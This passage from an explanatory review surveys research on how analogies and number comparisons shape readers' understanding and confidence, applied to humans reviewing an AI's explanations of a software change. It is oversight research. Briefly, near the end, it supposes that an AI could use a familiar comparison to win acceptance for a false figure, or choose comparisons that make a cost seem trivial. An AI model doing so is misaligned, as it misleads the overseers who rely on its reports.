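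All of this evidence is observational. Spiro and colleagues collected the examples from open-ended discussions with medical students, in research that was mostly about other matters. They call the misconceptions common but give no figures, and refer readers to other publications for their methods and results. They describe no comparison group that learned the same topics without analogies. Students might have neglected the acceleration of blood however they were taught, because it is harder to understand than the width of a pipe. Researchers who start from students' mistakes and look for the analogies behind them will also miss the analogies that did no harm.

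*The Use of Analogies in Learning Scientific Concepts in Psychology* cites some contrary evidence from a 1988 study by Vosniadou and Schommer, in which analogies led to no more erroneous inferences than literal text did. But those readers were children learning something for the first time, and Spiro and colleagues were concerned with what happens later. Their cases show convincingly that trained people can hold false beliefs that match an analogy, but not how often the analogy caused those beliefs.

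### Inferences that readers remember as statements

Memory experiments can come closer to establishing a cause, because researchers decide who reads the analogy. In *Memory for Analogies and Analogical Inferences* (1999), Blanchette and Dunbar gave 48 students a text about a public debate, either on legalising marijuana or on paying for sports stadiums with public money. For half the students, the text ended with an analogy. The marijuana analogy was Prohibition, when a ban on alcohol led criminal organisations to take over its production and distribution. The text never said that the ban on marijuana had the same effect.

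A week later, 44 of the students came back and wrote down everything they could remember from the text. Of the 12 who had read a three-page version with the analogy, nine included at least one analogical inference, such as that criminal organisations run the marijuana trade because it is illegal. Only two of the 12 mentioned the analogy itself. Without the analogy, three of 11 students included such a statement, presumably from general knowledge. (The paper prints three of 12, but its total and its chi-square value fit 11.)

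When the text was a single paragraph, the analogy did not significantly change how many students included an inference, and seven of the 11 who had read the analogy mentioned it. Blanchette and Dunbar concluded that people need a fair amount of information about the target before they absorb inferences in this way. But with only 10 to 12 students in each group, the difference between the long and short texts could easily be due to chance.

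People may remember something they leave out of a written summary, so Blanchette and Dunbar (2002), in *Representational Change and Analogy*, used recognition tests, in which people saw a mixture of old and new sentences and had to pick out those they had read. Over four experiments, people who had read an analogy picked out inferences that the text had not contained, at average rates of 44% to 67%. Most of them remembered reading about the base, but they could not distinguish what the text said about the target from what they had concluded about it.

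Psychologists at Northwestern University then tested whether people resist inferences they dislike. They gave 77 students arguments for and against equal rights for gay people, and half the students also read a paragraph comparing the situation to the past persecution of left-handed people. Fifteen minutes later, the students judged which of 15 sentences they had read. Four of the sentences applied a statement about left-handed people to gay people, such as that they are a natural part of human biological variation. Students who had read the analogy wrongly recognised 35% of these sentences, compared with 15% among students who had not. The two groups did not differ on the other kinds of sentence.

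Students made this mistake about as often whether their attitudes towards gay people were negative or positive, and whether or not they found the analogy convincing. The result for attitudes comes from only 29 people, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.37 to be statistically significant, and the study could have missed a moderate effect.

A second experiment with 44 students ruled out a simpler explanation, that the sentences merely sounded familiar. It added sentences with almost the same wording but the opposite meaning, and students in both groups accepted only about a tenth of these. The experiment also shows how unreliable memory for text is in general. Students who had read the analogy accepted 39% of the inferences, but also 30% of other plausible sentences they had never seen.

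In another Northwestern study, 20 students read nine short stories, expecting questions afterwards. Nobody told them that there was an analogy. In one story, a rich widow dies in suspicious circumstances. Half the students read that her niece flew in when she heard the news. The other half read that the niece had been in the same city and left town. In a later story, a rich man dies and his nephew George flies to Rio de Janeiro, but it is unclear whether he is arriving or fleeing. About 20 minutes after reading, students said that a later story had stated an idea 72.5% of the time if the idea matched the version of the earlier story they had read, and 25% of the time if it matched the other version.

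The researchers repeated the experiment with earlier stories that mentioned both possible ideas but put only one in the matching role. In one story, a scientist finds an odd-looking lizard that turns out to be either a new species or a mutant caused by pollution, and the other possibility comes up later in connection with other work. Students then read about an odd-looking sea turtle and tended to interpret it as they had the lizard. This fits structure-mapping theory because students carried over the idea that had the same role in both stories, even though the other idea had come up more often.

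| What people read | Delay before the test | Inferences accepted or recalled | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pages on a public debate | A week | 75% with the analogy | 27% without it |
| One paragraph on a public debate | A week | 36% with the analogy | 20% without it |
| Arguments about gay rights, first experiment | 15 minutes | 35% with the analogy | 15% without it |
| Arguments about gay rights, second experiment | 15 minutes | 39% with the analogy | 23% without it |
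| Pairs of similar stories | About 20 minutes | 72.5% for the idea in the earlier story | 25% for the alternative |
| Pairs of similar stories, both ideas mentioned | About 20 minutes | 58% for the idea in the matching role | 31% for the other idea |

The first two rows show the percentage of people who recalled at least one inference. The other rows show the average percentage of test sentences that people accepted.

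### Why a later warning may not help

This kind of mistake is harder to notice than ordinary forgetting. A reviewer who has forgotten whether a cached price can go out of date may notice the gap and look it up, but one who wrongly remembers reading that it can't has no reason to check, and will trust their own guess as much as a statement in the AI's note.

People also seem to make these inferences while reading, before they are tested. In a third version of the story experiment, a later sentence revealed that George had fled. Students took about a third longer to read such sentences when they contradicted what the earlier story suggested (182 milliseconds per syllable instead of 137). Most students were unaware of making these inferences, since in the first version 80% said that every story had made complete sense on its own.

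If a later warning says only that the comparison is imperfect, readers have to work out which of their beliefs came from it. Someone who remembers an inference as part of the text cannot do this. A warning that states the missing fact, for instance that a cached price may be out of date, should work better because it directly contradicts the false belief. Both points are predictions, because none of these experiments included a warning.

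These results may not carry over to the desk analogy. In each experiment, the text stated the relevant fact about the base, such as what happened under Prohibition, and readers only had to apply it to the topic being explained. The AI's note never mentions that a file leaves the archive, so the reviewer has to supply that fact before applying it. The experiments also measured errors about what people had read, not about what was true, and many of the inferences were reasonable. Participants could not reread the text, whereas an overseer usually can.

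Someone who reviews changes to the same system for months may be more likely to confuse a note's contents with their own conclusions than an overseer who decides within a minute of reading it and has little time to do so. Blanchette and Dunbar describe a similar pattern in laboratories that Dunbar had followed. Analogies often contributed to a discovery there, but when he interviewed the scientists some time later, they remembered the discovery and often not the analogy.

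### Readers who already know something about the target

A beginner may have only the analogy to rely on, while a more knowledgeable reader has other information that the analogy could support or displace. In *Use of Analogy in Learning Scientific Concepts*, Donnelly and McDaniel began with concepts unfamiliar to their readers. Over four experiments, they compared literal explanations with analogies and tested readers on basic details and inferences. Readers of the literal version did better on the details, and readers of the analogy did better on the inferences.

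The loss of detail can be avoided. *Learning with Analogy and Elaborative Interrogation* (McDaniel and Donnelly) found that when key words were highlighted in a text with an analogy, its readers learned roughly as many facts as readers of a literal text. Adding diagrams had no effect. Donnelly's dissertation, *Does analogy enhance comprehension of scientific concepts?* (1990), found that learners did remarkably well on both kinds of question when they had to map the base onto the target themselves, but worse when they had to come up with the base.

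Donnelly and McDaniel (2000), in *Analogy with knowledgeable learners*, then studied concepts that college students already knew something about. They presented each concept either literally or through an analogy, and either encouraged students to use what they knew or discouraged them from doing so. The analogy raised scores on a multiple-choice test when students were discouraged from using their knowledge, and lowered scores when they were encouraged to use it. Perhaps students who could use their own knowledge had a better starting point than the analogy, which then interfered.

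This suggests that an engineer who has worked with caches should get a literal description of the change, while a reviewer who has never seen one might gain from the desk analogy. But this was a single experiment and did not compare experts with novices. The students were all at about the same level but varied in how easily they could use their knowledge. The loss of details, such as the fact that the cache copies a price instead of moving it, also matters a good deal for a lay reviewer.

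Readers' knowledge of the base also matters, as the circuit experiments suggested. Among college students who read a text about weather systems and knew little about the subject, those who better understood an analogous everyday situation learned more. But part of this advantage appeared whether or not the text contained the analogy, and only one measure showed that the analogy's benefit depended on this knowledge. Students who understand everyday systems well may simply be better at learning about new ones.

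### A rowing crew and its corrections

Most of the problems described so far involved single analogies. Defenders of these analogies can reply that a teacher should correct an imperfect analogy instead of giving it up, but an overseer reading an AI's note usually has no teacher to correct it. Gray and Holyoak (2021) discuss the comparison of a cell to a restaurant kitchen. Kitchens do not reproduce by splitting in two, but the comparison can still bring out the most important relations as long as the instructor recognises its shortcomings.

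Spiro and colleagues doubted that stating an analogy's limits is enough, because in their experience students remember the analogy and forget the caveats. They proposed adding analogies, each chosen to correct a fault in an earlier one, and developed a set of them to explain how muscles contract.

A muscle fibre contains filaments of two proteins, actin and myosin. Tiny arms on the myosin, called cross-bridges, grip the actin filaments and pull them towards the middle. Each arm then lets go, grips the actin further along and pulls again, while other arms stop the actin from slipping back. The strength of the contraction depends on how many arms are pulling at any moment.

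Medical students often learn how muscle fibres contract through the analogy of a rowing crew. It gives a good picture of many small arms moving back and forth against a resistance. But rowers pull in time, which cross-bridges do not, and oars can get tangled if the boat is too short. A crew also moves its boat in one direction, and nothing in the analogy corresponds to the fibre becoming thinner as it stretches.

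The first correction puts two crews in the same boat, facing each other, so that they pull towards the middle. But their oars still slip through the water, whereas cross-bridges hold on to something. The next analogy is therefore a turnbuckle, a metal fitting that draws two rods together as you turn it. It shows the inward pull and the limit on how far the fibre can shorten, but it has no arms, so students need to keep the rowers in mind as well.

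To show the limit on stretching, Spiro and colleagues compared the muscle's covering to Chinese finger cuffs, a woven tube that gets thinner as you pull it and then stops stretching. Finally, they imagined a galley where someone calls out the numbers of the rowers who should row. Only some of them pull on each stroke, which corrects the impression that all the arms work in unison. The researchers found it hard to think of a separate analogy for how the arms get their energy, though they noted that rowers also have to take in energy and use it up.

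Students then combine the analogies into one mental picture and focus on whichever part suits the question, such as the finger cuffs when a muscle is long or the turnbuckle when it is short. Spiro and colleagues reported that this worked well in informal use and was easy to manage, but they had not completed formal tests. They also reported no comparison of students who had heard caveats with students who had not, so their preference for more analogies over clearer warnings rests on impressions from teaching and interviews.

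Extra material can also interfere with learning. In *Creating Retroactive and Proactive Interference in Multimedia Learning*, Mayer, DeLeeuw and Ayres taught college students how hydraulic brakes work and gave some of them additional lessons on caliper and air brakes. Across two experiments, the additional lessons interfered with what students learned about hydraulic brakes. This shows that learners may not keep several similar systems apart as easily as the rowing example assumes. It does not refute corrective analogies, because the additional lessons were not designed to correct errors.

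A second analogy could correct the desk analogy in the same way. The AI might add that a cache is also like a printed price list, which does not change when the shop changes its prices. Readers could then learn from the desk why a cache is fast and from the price list why it can be wrong. But whoever adds the second analogy has to know what the first gets wrong, and if the AI's account of the cache is mistaken, the second may repeat the mistake. A plain statement that cached copies can go out of date would make the same correction in fewer words. Spiro and colleagues did not report testing their series of analogies against a plain explanation of how muscles contract.

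## Science texts with analogies: what readers understood and what they thought they understood

The studies of circuits, medicine and memory recorded what people got wrong, but hardly any asked people how well they thought they had understood. Overseers rely on their own estimate of their understanding when deciding whether to look further or approve the work. Psychologists who study reading have measured both understanding and people's estimates of it, and a group centred on the University of Illinois at Chicago has done so for texts containing analogies.

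### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to overestimate how well they understand the workings of everyday things. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, after 12 studies. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. Next, they wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

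Participants' ratings of their own understanding fell after they tried to write an explanation, and fell further after the question. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta). They were also more confident about devices they knew well or whose parts they could see. The base of an analogy is usually familiar and easy to picture too, so people may be overconfident about it and carry that confidence over to the target.

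Researchers disagree about why the ratings fall. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce what it does, partly because "How does this work?" can ask for either. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz found that people estimated their understanding more accurately when told to think about the physical mechanism. In three preregistered studies in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, people who had tried to explain how a zip works also lowered their ratings for unrelated things, such as how snow forms. Thinking about zips can't have shown them a gap in their knowledge of snow, so a fall in ratings is a poor measure of how much someone has misunderstood. Researchers also need to test what people understand.

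The last step of the procedure most resembles an overseer reading an AI's explanation. People's ratings rose again after they read the expert's explanation, sometimes above where they had started. Rozenblit and Keil took this as a sign that people had read and understood it. Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley (2025), in *Do Analogies in Geoscience Textbooks Inflate Judgments of Understanding?*, doubt this and suggest that reading an expert's account can revive the illusion. In their own research, students greatly overestimated how well they had understood expert texts.

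### Confidence and understanding in a climate unit

In *Reading an Analogy Can Cause the Illusion of Comprehension*, Jaeger and Wiley (2015) looked for this illusion in sixth-grade science pupils using a multimedia unit on the causes of climate change. Graphs and analogies appeared to make it harder for the pupils to judge how much they had learned.

Griffin and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the study, report that pupils' judgements of their understanding did not generally rise in it, though its title might suggest that the analogies made them more confident. The pupils became overconfident mostly because the analogy lowered their actual understanding while their estimates stayed much the same. Readers who have understood less need a better explanation, rather than the warning they would need if their confidence had risen without cause.

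### How readers judge their own understanding

Readers cannot inspect their understanding directly, so they infer it from what they notice while reading. Some go by how interesting, familiar or easy a text was, or by how much of it they remember. Others ask themselves whether they could explain the process it describes. Trying to explain it is useful even when the attempt fails, because readers who get stuck learn which topic to go back to.

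In *When Analogies Harm*, Wiley, Jaeger and colleagues (2018) expected analogies to mislead mainly readers who judge their understanding by how familiar or interesting a text seems. One of their texts compared global warming to a car parked in the sun. A reader who has often climbed into a hot car may feel sure of this topic, although the test is about the atmosphere. Another text compared the body's hormone system to satellite television, which may not interest the same reader. The car analogy would then raise the reader's judgement of their own understanding and the television analogy would not, for reasons unrelated to what they had understood.

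In the first experiment, 83 students read texts of about 550 words on atoms, vision, the circulation of blood, weather and lightning. About half the students read versions with an analogy, which added 188 words on average. The weather text, for instance, compared wind to air escaping from a balloon. After each text, the students predicted how many of five questions they would get right. They took the tests after the last text and then described what they had based their predictions on. Two raters, who did not know which version a student had read, sorted these descriptions into two groups. One group included descriptions such as "If I was interested in the text I felt I would do better", and the other included descriptions such as "I mentally tried to explain the main ideas".

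The analogies in the first experiment did not raise test scores. For the second experiment, with 98 students, the researchers dropped the text that compared atoms to the solar system, added two new texts, and spread each analogy through its text instead of putting it all at the start. They also gave students a practice text and test to show them what kind of question to expect. This time, analogies raised the average score from 2.24 to 2.61 out of 5, or about seven percentage points. Students' predictions of their scores hardly changed, from 2.64 without analogies to 2.76 with them, so their overconfidence was, if anything, slightly smaller with analogies.

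If the researchers had stopped there, the analogies would have looked like a plain success. But the students' relative accuracy, the correlation between their predictions and their scores across topics, depended on what they had gone by:

| Experiment and basis of judgement | Without analogies | With analogies |
|---|---|---|
| First: interest, familiarity, ease or memory | 0.20 (25 readers) | −0.13 (25 readers) |
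| First: whether they could explain the ideas | 0.19 (14 readers) | 0.36 (19 readers) |
| Second: interest, familiarity, ease or memory | 0.19 (33 readers) | −0.12 (30 readers) |
| Second: whether they could explain the ideas | 0.21 (17 readers) | 0.35 (18 readers) |

More than 60% of the readers judged their understanding by interest, familiarity, ease or memory. When these readers had analogies, they tended to do worst on the topics they felt surest about. In both experiments, the effect of analogies differed significantly between these readers and those who used other cues.

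The negative averages are less certain. In each experiment the average is less than two standard errors below zero, and the two combined are only slightly more than two below. It is safer to conclude that these readers could tell almost nothing from their feelings about where they had understood well than that those feelings were reliably wrong. For readers who went by interest or familiarity, the difference between texts with and without analogies was significant only in the second experiment. Across all readers, analogies had no significant effect on relative accuracy in either experiment.

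Wiley and colleagues contrast this with research on pictures. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people predicted higher scores for a text about lightning when it came with pictures, even decorative photographs that taught them nothing. Those readers seem to have believed that pictures help in general. Students in the 2018 experiments did not raise their predictions across the board when they saw analogies. They seem to have raised them for some topics and lowered them for others, depending on how familiar or interesting they found each comparison. This would leave the average prediction unchanged but make the students' ranking of the topics less accurate.

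The average gain in test scores may also hide differences between readers. Wiley and colleagues cite an earlier study from their group in which an analogy running through a text on El Niño improved understanding among students with weak spatial skills but reduced it among those with strong spatial skills.

### A misdirected hour of checking

Even a weak negative correlation can waste a good deal of an overseer's time. Suppose an AI submits a software change in five parts and explains each with an analogy. The reviewer has an hour to check them and judges each explanation by how familiar the analogy feels. For each part, the table shows how many of five questions the reviewer expects to get right and how many they would actually get right. The reviewer divides the hour in proportion to the mistakes they expect to make, but it would be better to divide it in proportion to their actual mistakes.

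| Part of the change | Comparison | Expected score | Actual score | Minutes given | Minutes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache | Files on a desk | 5 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Login token | A cloakroom ticket | 4 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Request queue | The line at a bakery | 3 | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| Load balancer | Air traffic control | 2 | 4 | 18 | 6 |
| Database lock | The token a driver carries on a single-track railway | 1 | 2 | 24 | 18 |

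Both sets of scores average 3. To get the correlation, take each score's distance from that average, multiply the two distances for each part and add up the products, which gives −1. Then divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, 10 and 4:

r = −1 / √(10 × 4) = −0.16

This is close to the averages in the experiments. The reviewer spends no time on the cache, where the code that refreshes old prices may be missing, and three times as long as necessary on the load balancer. Only 36 of the 60 minutes go where they are needed. If the reviewer had ignored their own feelings and spent 12 minutes on each part, 48 minutes would have gone where they were needed.

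The example is invented and assumes that reviewers check most where they feel least sure. Students in the experiments did not choose what to reread, so the experiments show that students' judgements of their own understanding would have been a poor guide to rereading, but not how students would have used those judgements.

### Asking readers whether they could explain it

In the first two experiments, readers chose how to judge their own understanding. Those who tried to explain the ideas may also have differed from the others in other ways, such as reading more carefully. Readers described their methods only after the tests, so remembering a hard test could have affected what they reported.

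The third experiment, with 100 students, dealt with both problems by randomly assigning how students judged the texts, all of which contained analogies. Half of the students were told that the tests might ask about connections, conclusions, and how or why a process happens. They were to judge each text by whether they could answer such questions, for instance whether they could explain digestion to a friend. The other half were told that they could judge by how easy, interesting or familiar a text was, or by how much of it they would remember.

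Average relative accuracy was 0.34 among students instructed to think about explaining, and 0.06 among the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in their predictions or test scores. The comparison had no neutral group, so in principle the second set of instructions could have lowered accuracy and the first might not have raised it. That seems unlikely, because the readers of analogies in the second experiment, who had no such instructions, also averaged about 0.06.

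The size of the gain depends on the statistic. Wiley and colleagues preferred the ordinary Pearson correlation used above, which takes account of how far apart the scores are. They also calculated gamma, which compares topics two at a time and counts only whether the predictions and the scores put them in the same order:

gamma = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all such pairs)

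For the invented reviewer, three pairs of parts are in the same order, five are in the opposite order and two are tied, so gamma is −0.25. For the students in the third experiment, gamma averaged 0.18 with the instructions about explaining and 0.07 with the others, a difference that was far from significant. A third measure showed no significant difference either. There are good reasons to prefer the Pearson figure, because with only five questions per topic, ties are common and gamma is crude. But all three measures had shown the same pattern in the first two experiments, and here the effect is clear only on Pearson, so the result needs to be replicated.

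The third experiment did not show that analogies helped either. It had no group that read plain texts with the same instructions, and such a group might have done just as well. Similar instructions have worked elsewhere without depending on analogies. In *Improving Metacomprehension Accuracy in an Undergraduate Course Context* (Wiley, Griffin and colleagues, 2016), students in a research methods course judged their understanding more accurately when their instructions encouraged them to expect comprehension questions and to explain the material to themselves. Their learning also differed depending on the instructions.

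For the reviewer, the equivalent question would be "Could I explain to a colleague how the cached price is kept up to date?" The desk comparison doesn't explain this, so a reviewer who tried to answer honestly would notice that they didn't know.

### How textbooks use analogies

The texts in the 2018 experiments explained in detail how each analogy matched its topic. Textbooks seldom do this. Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley cite a survey that found 874 analogies in seven widely used textbooks and online resources for introductory geoscience. For 81% of them, or about 700, the writers didn't explain how the familiar thing matched the geological one. They mostly just said that one was like the other, much as the AI did with the desk and the cache.

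Some textbook analogies use things that aren't familiar to students. Griffin, Jaeger and colleagues (2024), in *Analogies in Geology Textbooks May Create Illusions of Understanding*, asked 76 students to rate their familiarity with 28 things that textbooks use to explain geology. Most students gave the highest rating to blankets and floating ice cubes, and the lowest to giant rasps and adding ballast to a submarine.

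The students then read 28 sentences about geology, half of them with the textbook's analogy and half without. On a five-point scale, those who saw the analogies rated the geological concepts as more familiar (2.90 against 2.03) and expected to understand more of a short text about them (3.24 against 2.62). Both effects were large, but the paper seems to have swapped their sizes. Based on the averages, they should be about 1.02 standard deviations for familiarity and 0.77 for expected understanding. Ratings of 4 or 5 were rare unless the sentence contained an analogy.

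Students who were more familiar with the everyday things also expected to understand more of the geology. The correlation was 0.53 among students who read the analogies and 0.25 among those who didn't, which fits the idea that readers transfer their confidence from the familiar subject to the new one. But with about 38 students in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Single sentences and whole texts

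The 2025 experiments by Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley tested whether this effect lasts when people read more than a sentence. The first experiment used 61 students who had not taken a college geoscience course and 37 statements of one or two sentences from a geology textbook. One statement explained that magma rises because it is less dense than solid rock. Half of the students also read that it rises the way oil rises above vinegar in salad dressing. The students rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to understand a short text about each concept.

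The average rating was 2.96 without analogies and 3.45 with them, and it was not lower with the analogy for any of the 37 concepts. Ratings were higher overall even though the analogies made the statements about nine words longer and grammatically harder, and students within each group gave lower ratings to harder statements.

In the second experiment, 54 students read six textbook passages of 900 to 1,100 words, with those same statements in their original places. Only one group's passages contained the analogies, about six in each. Neither version explained the mappings. After each passage, students predicted how many of five questions they would get right, and later took the tests.

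| | 37 short statements | Six texts of about 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 61 | 54 |
| What they estimated | How well they would understand a short text on the concept | How many of five questions they would get right |
| Effect of analogies on estimates | Up from 2.96 to 3.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 | None on average |
| Effect of analogies on understanding | No test | None on average; lower on two topics |

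Students were badly overconfident about the long texts, and about equally so whether or not they had read analogies. On average, they expected 1.19 more correct answers out of five than they got, or 24 percentage points.

The two topics with lower scores were weathering and the uplift of land, each down by about half a standard deviation (p = .05 and .06). On weathering, the analogies also increased overconfidence, from 0.23 to 1.07 questions, mainly because students scored lower. These results are only suggestive, because six separate comparisons have roughly a one-in-four chance of producing at least one result at the .05 level by luck, and the overall analysis found no sign that the effect of analogies varied between topics.

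In these results, analogies inflated confidence for short statements but not for whole texts. Griffin and colleagues offer some reasons for the difference. Statements with analogies made up only about a quarter of the sentences in the long texts, so the rest may have outweighed them. Readers also tend to be less confident about longer texts, and the analogies added about 64 words to each.

The experiments differed in more than length, though. Students in the first were guessing about a text they had not read and were not tested, so their higher ratings were not necessarily mistaken. Students in the second predicted a score after reading the text. The second experiment was also small. If its groups were about equal in size, it could have missed an effect of up to half a standard deviation, although probably not one as large as the 0.7 the short statements produced.

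### Newer results from the geoscience project

In a later poster from the same project, *Effects of instructional analogies on illusions of understanding in Introductory Geoscience*, Wiley, Griffin and colleagues report that simple analogies in textbook excerpts of about 1,000 words inflated students' judgements of their own understanding without improving it. This contradicts the 2025 result. One group in the newer work had analogies on only some of the topics, a condition missing from the 2025 experiment. Readers who see both kinds of text may notice the contrast and rate the texts with analogies higher, but the poster does not settle whether this explains the disagreement.

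*Understanding the Effects of Simple Analogies on Comprehension and Metacomprehension in Geoscience* (2026) tested students in an introductory geoscience lab. Simple analogies in their texts lowered both their comprehension and the accuracy with which they judged it. As in the 2018 study, students who based these judgements on the quality of their understanding were more accurate than those who relied on surface impressions. This advantage was greatest for texts without analogies, whereas in 2018 it appeared only for texts with them. Checking their own understanding may therefore protect readers from the effects of a simple analogy less than the 2018 results suggested.

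More detailed analogies worked better. A textbook might say only that a continental glacier spreads like honey on a plate. The project's poster adds that honey is too weak to pile up in a tall column, so it flows outwards into a wide, thin layer. This explains how the base of the analogy behaves, which is the kind of knowledge many students in the water-tank experiment lacked. The poster reports better understanding and more accurate judgements when this elaboration came with images. Other members of the project, LaDue and Rhoades (2026), agree in their workshop slides, *Getting the Most out of Analogies in the Geoscience Classroom*, that richer analogies improve understanding, but say that added images do not help.

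The slides also state that simple analogies inflate novices' judgements "even when the analogies make no sense". They cite the 2025 paper for this, but neither of its experiments used nonsensical analogies. If true, the claim would be strong evidence that readers respond to the mere presence of something familiar.

The project runs from 2023 to 2027. According to its ECR Hub page, the researchers plan to ask students, before they take the tests, which topics they would restudy. That would show whether analogies lead people to neglect the topics they understand least, as in the invented example of the hour of checking. The researchers also plan to try a short online tutorial on how to map an analogy, with a warning about false confidence.

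### Whether an AI's summary is more like a sentence or a text

The note about the cache closely resembles the short statements. It is one sentence long, it doesn't explain how the parts of the comparison correspond to caching, and the reviewer reads it before deciding whether to look further. On this evidence, the desk comparison would probably give a newcomer higher expectations of understanding caching than a plain sentence would.

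It is harder to predict what the reviewer would do with that expectation. Someone who thinks they can understand a topic might be more willing to open the code, which would be good. They might instead feel that they already understand it and approve the change without reading the code. Griffin and colleagues raise a concern similar to the second case about students who skim a textbook for key sentences and read closely only when something seems unfamiliar. An analogy could make a strange concept seem familiar enough that a reader skips it.

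A long report on an AI agent's work, with a few analogies among many paragraphs of direct explanation, is more like the 1,000-word texts. For texts of that length, the published experiment gives no reason to expect analogies to make readers more confident, but the newer poster gives some. However, a long report often opens with a summary of a few sentences, and a busy overseer may read only that, which makes the report effectively a short text for them.

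An overseer with several pieces of work to check must also decide where to look first, and the 2018 experiments are the closest match to that problem. Analogies could leave the overseer's average confidence unchanged, and even improve their average understanding, yet make them unable to tell which pieces need checking.

All of these conclusions are extrapolated from studies of students who knew little about the subject, had no stake in the outcome and could not question the author. Wiley and colleagues leave open how analogies affect the judgements of people who know more, such as an engineer reviewing a colleague's system. Overseers can also ask the AI for more explanation, which may or may not help. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that people can mistake what they could easily find out from a search engine or an AI for something they already know, and a shallow explanation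 for a deep one. The paper did not test this in an experiment, but its argument suggests that a reviewer could feel sure about the cache just because they could ask the AI about it, even if they never do.

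## Everyday comparisons for numbers and risks

Everyday comparisons for numbers are easier to study than analogies for magma or caching, where researchers have to write a test before they can know what a reader has understood. If an AI reports that a country covers 307,373 square miles, or that a treatment harms 1 patient in 900, researchers can check people's answers against the correct figure. They can measure whether a comparison helps people remember the figure, judge its size or notice that someone has changed it. They have done this with newspaper readers and patients, but not with overseers.

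### Comparison sentences in the news

Many people have trouble with very large numbers. Nautilus' *How to Understand Extreme Numbers* describes two experiments in which about 35% of participants could compare numbers within the millions or within the billions, but placed a million, a billion and a trillion at equal distances on a line. Many treated 980 million and 2 billion as nearly the same. An overseer who thinks this way could easily miss an error in an AI's report that changes millions to billions.

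Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman (2016), in *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News*, tried to help such readers by adding a single sentence, which they call a perspective. They asked online workers to write perspectives for figures from news articles. For the statement that Americans own almost 300 million firearms, the top-rated perspective was that this is about one for every person in the country. Hollingworth gives two more examples in *BE Bites*: a million homeless people is about 12% of the population of Honduras, and 400 feet is about the height of a 40-storey building.

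In three randomised experiments with more than 3,200 participants, these sentences substantially improved people's ability to recall figures they had read, estimate figures they had not read, and detect errors in figures that the researchers had altered. Detecting errors is the closest of these tasks to an overseer's work. Someone who knows that there is about one firearm per person can see that a figure of 3 billion firearms must be wrong, because it would mean about nine each. Without the comparison, they may not notice that 3 billion is less plausible than 300 million.

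Readers who catch more altered figures are judging better only if they do not also doubt more of the correct ones. Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives*, also point out that the 2016 experiments tested only a handful of sentences. An AI's first attempt at a comparison may be less helpful than one that people have chosen as good.

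A comparison sentence of this kind contains a small calculation:

figure ≈ multiplier × familiar quantity

A reader who already knows the familiar quantity in a comparison can use it to check the unfamiliar one. Suppose the AI writes that the shop's cache will save 2 million database queries a day. The reviewer doesn't know whether that is a lot, but does know that the shop gets about 5,000 visitors a day. That makes 400 queries per visitor, which seems too many for people who look at a dozen products each, so the reviewer has a reason to ask about the figure. The check works because the reviewer knew the number of visitors independently. If the AI had also supplied that number and got it wrong by the same factor, the result would have looked reasonable.

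### Familiar states and simple multipliers

Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein (2018), in *To Put That in Perspective*, ran experiments with more than 1,000 participants to find which comparisons with US states best convey the areas and populations of countries. Familiar states with simple multipliers worked best, even when another state was a closer match. Microsoft, where the researchers worked, gives the example of Pakistan, whose size Americans grasp more easily as twice California than as five times Georgia. Twice California is about 7% too large and five times Georgia about 3% too small, but for most purposes the easier comparison is worth the small loss of accuracy. The benefits for comprehension lasted up to six weeks.

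This finding has not always been applied. Nautilus noted that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, described Argentina as about ten times the size of Nevada. Texas would have been a more familiar comparison, and Argentina is almost exactly four times its size.

He et al., who tested analogies for an AI's stated accuracy, cite two meta-analyses that found metaphors more persuasive than literal messages when they start from something familiar. Familiarity may therefore help an AI win acceptance for a false figure as well as help a reader grasp a true one, although none of the experiments with comparison sentences was designed to test this.

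People who choose comparisons tend to go by what readers like. When Microsoft's staff had to decide whether Bing should express calories as minutes of walking or of running, a survey found that people liked running, so they chose running. Cao and colleagues also studied preferences. Their participants played the part of an editor trying to make news articles more readable, and chose between comparisons from three sources:

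| Source of the comparison | A $100 million cut in US military spending |
|---|---|
| A fixed rule that divides by the population | About $0.30 per person in the United States |
| Suggestions from online workers | About the cost of a private high-end jet |
| A program that searches Wikipedia for quantities related to the article | About 0.01% of the US military budget |

The fixed rule did about as well as the Wikipedia program on average, and both beat the workers' suggestions. A combination of all three did best, because editors' preferences varied, as did the comparisons that suited each article. But the comparison an editor likes may not be the one that best helps a reader spot a wrong figure.

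The three comparisons also give quite different impressions of the same cut. Thirty cents sounds like nothing, while a private jet sounds like a lot of money. All three are roughly correct, so an overseer who checked the arithmetic would find no fault in them. But the journalist or AI who chooses the comparison can influence whether $100 million seems worth worrying about.

### Why these comparisons have less to go wrong

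"Syria is about the size of Florida" is a much narrower comparison than "a cache is like a desk". It conveys only size, without the connected relations that led to the false conclusion about cached prices. Florida's area has no such connection to its coastline or its government, so readers have little reason to conclude anything else about Syria.

The good results with comparison sentences are weak evidence that analogies help people understand how something works. The experiments show that people can use a familiar quantity to judge an unfamiliar one, which is simpler than working out when a cached price goes out of date.

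Even a comparison between two quantities can leave out something important, particularly when they are risks. An AI might say that an update is as likely to lose a customer's order history as a car is to get a puncture on a long journey. The probabilities may match, but a puncture delays the driver by an hour, while the order history may be permanently lost. *Defining reasonable patient standard and preference for shared decision making among patients*, a survey of people having anaesthesia in Singapore, suggests that this difference in consequences matters. Patients considered a risk more serious when the question named a complication of anaesthesia than when it used a life event with the same probability. The life events came first in the survey, so question order could account for part of the difference. Still, patients would be sensible to worry more about a complication that could injure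 them than about an equally likely event that could not.

### Risks that all look smaller

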